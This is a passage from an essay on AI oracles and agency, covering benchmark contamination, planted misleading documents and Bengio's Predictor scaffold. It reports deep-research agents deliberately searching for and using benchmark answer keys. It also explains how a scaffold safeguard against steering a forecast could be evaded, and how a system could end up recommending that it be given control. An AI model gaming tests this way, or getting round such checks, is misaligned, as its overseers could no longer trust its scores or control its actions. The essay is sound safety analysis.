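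Besides reasoning, the agent could search the web and run programs it wrote. It solved 46 problems when it could run programs but not search the web. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so the difference of three may be due to chance. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, most of which the agents didn't receive, and the researchers conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the literature. An oracle that looks nothing up may therefore still depend on extensive reading during training.

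The agents didn't need much equipment. Each task ran on a machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, although the language model ran on its provider's servers. In one problem, the agents had to find the size of the patterns that form when a fluid flows over a flat plate. They were expected to solve the equations of flow on a computer, which replaces a laboratory experiment because physicists already know the equations.

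The one problem that no agent solved went in the opposite direction, from a given curve to a differential equation that would produce it. This failure is weak evidence because the solution also fit the terms of the question only loosely, but inferring a rule from observations is the difficult direction in the sluice example too.

All of these problems came from experts who already had a solution, and most required known techniques. Chandra and colleagues say that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. A physicist has to choose a theory and a good question before calculating anything, and in the researchers' experience current agents are poor at making those choices.

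### Searching for evidence and searching for the answer key

To answer questions that require reading, developers build deep-research agents. The agent reasons about what it has found so far, sends a query to a search engine or opens a page, adds the result to its context, and repeats these steps until it is ready to answer. If someone asks whether the sluice ever jammed, the agent might find a newspaper's mention of repairs in 1987 and then look for that winter's council minutes.

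A flaw in the tests of these agents offers some evidence about what they pursue. Many test questions are online together with their answers, so an agent can find the answers while searching. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with medical questions. For 60 of 100 exam questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it hardly needed those pages.

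Leaked answers made more difference to another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. On one set of medical questions, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it retrieved a leaked answer and 79% of the time on the next turn.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined five agents on difficult web-search questions and found leaks in 2.1% to 11.2% of runs. Blocking the leaks lowered the agents' overall accuracy by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points. The agent with the most leaks answered 91.6% of the affected questions correctly before the researchers blocked its access, and 46.5% afterwards.

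These rates include accidental finds as well as deliberate searches for the answer key. Wang and colleagues treat test-related links in the search results as a sign that the agent was looking for them, but a search engine can return an exam website for a query that lists only symptoms. Pang and colleagues went further by reading individual runs and separating the agent's stated intention from what it found and what it used.

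In one run, an agent wrote that the question probably came from a benchmark and searched for the question's exact wording. It found the stored answer, but had already reached the same answer from independent sources. In another run, the agent opened a dataset entry because it might contain the answer, then relied on the answer it found there.

Both agents searched for the answer key, but they only read, and neither altered the key or made a false answer true. Outside a test, an oracle should look up answers that others have already worked out. To learn whether an agent pursues accuracy or marks, testers could leave an answer key containing a known mistake where the agent will find it, along with evidence that the answer is wrong. An agent that pursues marks would copy the mistake even after seeing the evidence.

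*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a related experiment, although its planted answers don't look like an answer key. Agents can solve each of its 100 tasks by combining ordinary records. In one task, they must identify the supplier that had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The researchers then added one plausible document containing a wrong answer, such as a trade review naming another supplier. The accuracy of four strong models fell by 66 to 88 percentage points.

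One of them, GPT-5.4, fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. It retrieved at least one truthful record in every task, but it searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1 and found a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. It could do the reasoning but usually stopped searching too soon, though in some runs it gave the false answer even after finding evidence against it.

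Zhu, Li and colleagues found the same weakness in agents that write long reports (*Is Deep Research Reliable?*, 2026). A single misleading document raised the average share of reports endorsing its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Most of the agents used one of three language models, and all three had classified these documents as misleading when the researchers asked them to check.

An agent that pursued accuracy by every available means would have kept checking. These agents seem to have learned to search until something looks like an answer, which counts against the idea that skill at answering questions automatically brings a drive for more information. But they answered these questions badly, so their behavior is weak evidence about an oracle that would answer them well. Companies have also released stronger models since GPT-5.4.

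One remedy is to make the agents more persistent. In one set of runs, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score with the false documents from 12 to 28 out of 100. An instruction that also told it to check summaries against the underlying records raised the score to 67. If developers used rewards to get the same persistence, they would reinforce whatever got the agent past an obstacle, and Yudkowsky's subgoals could arise that way.

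### Moving the choices into a scaffold

Bengio and colleagues want to put any agency an investigation needs in the scaffold around their Predictor, where the guardrail checks it for harm, so that no trained model has to be rewarded for results. A second trained model, the Explainer, generates statements that may be relevant to a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, and the system averages over them.

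For the river, such a scaffold could work like this:

1. It asks the Predictor for the chance of a flood on Friday and gets 50%.
2. For each available measurement, it asks how likely each reading is and what the forecast would then become.
3. It rejects any measurement that the Predictor considers too likely to cause harm.
4. It takes the measurement that should reduce the expected error most, or asks people to take it.
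5. It adds the reading to the Predictor's context and starts again, stopping when no remaining measurement is worth its cost.

The scaffold makes the choices in this procedure, not the Predictor, and a careless version of it would be another dam controller. If its options include opening the gates and it ranks them only by expected error, opening the gates comes first, and only the check for harm would prevent it. Without that check, the system as a whole would control the river even if the Predictor were perfectly honest.

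Since the code is open to inspection, its programmers can add a safeguard that makes the scaffold reject any step expected to change the forecast on average. Observing the river would pass this test. If the forecast starts at 50% and the gauge is right 80% of the time, a reading is equally likely to move the forecast to 80% or 20%, so the average stays at 50%. Opening the gates would be rejected because it would move the average to 99%.

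That safeguard would catch crude steering but miss some cleverer plans. For example, the scaffold might read the gauge, then open the gates if the gauge signals a flood and hold the water back if it doesn't. The river would still flood about half the time, so the average forecast would stay at 50% while the error fell almost to zero. To catch this plan, the scaffold must also check whether the river would have behaved the same way without the step.

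A scaffold that applies that rule strictly cannot run the coin-toss trial, because the trial has to move the sluice regardless of the rain, and that may change which weeks have floods. To get the answer, the town has to allow some interference with the river, but it can set limits beforehand, such as running the trial for only 20 weeks, on one sluice, and never when houses are at risk.

For questions that need only thought or reading, a scaffold can avoid world-directed optimization, since it can choose a calculation or a file based on the information it will provide, without favouring any state of the river. For questions that need intervention, the scaffold moves the optimization out of the trained network and into code and human decisions. This makes the system safer, because people can read the code, limit what it may do and stop it.

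The gain depends on keeping the difficult choices in readable code. Before the scaffold can rank experiments, they have to be proposed, and no short program can do that for a hard scientific question. Developers would probably need a trained model to propose them. If they rewarded that model whenever its proposals led to accurate forecasts, as Afifi and colleagues rewarded their forecaster's searches, they would again be selecting a network for the results it produces. They could instead train it to predict which experiments scientists have tried, but it might then be less inventive than a model rewarded for accurate forecasts.

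The system might also propose that it be given more control. *Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI asked for the best plan is itself one of the most effective resources people have, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. If the town asked how to learn as much as possible about its river, an honest system might recommend that the town let it run the gates. A scaffold that automatically carried out the top-ranked plan would then give the system control of the gates, so the town would need to keep that decision for itself.
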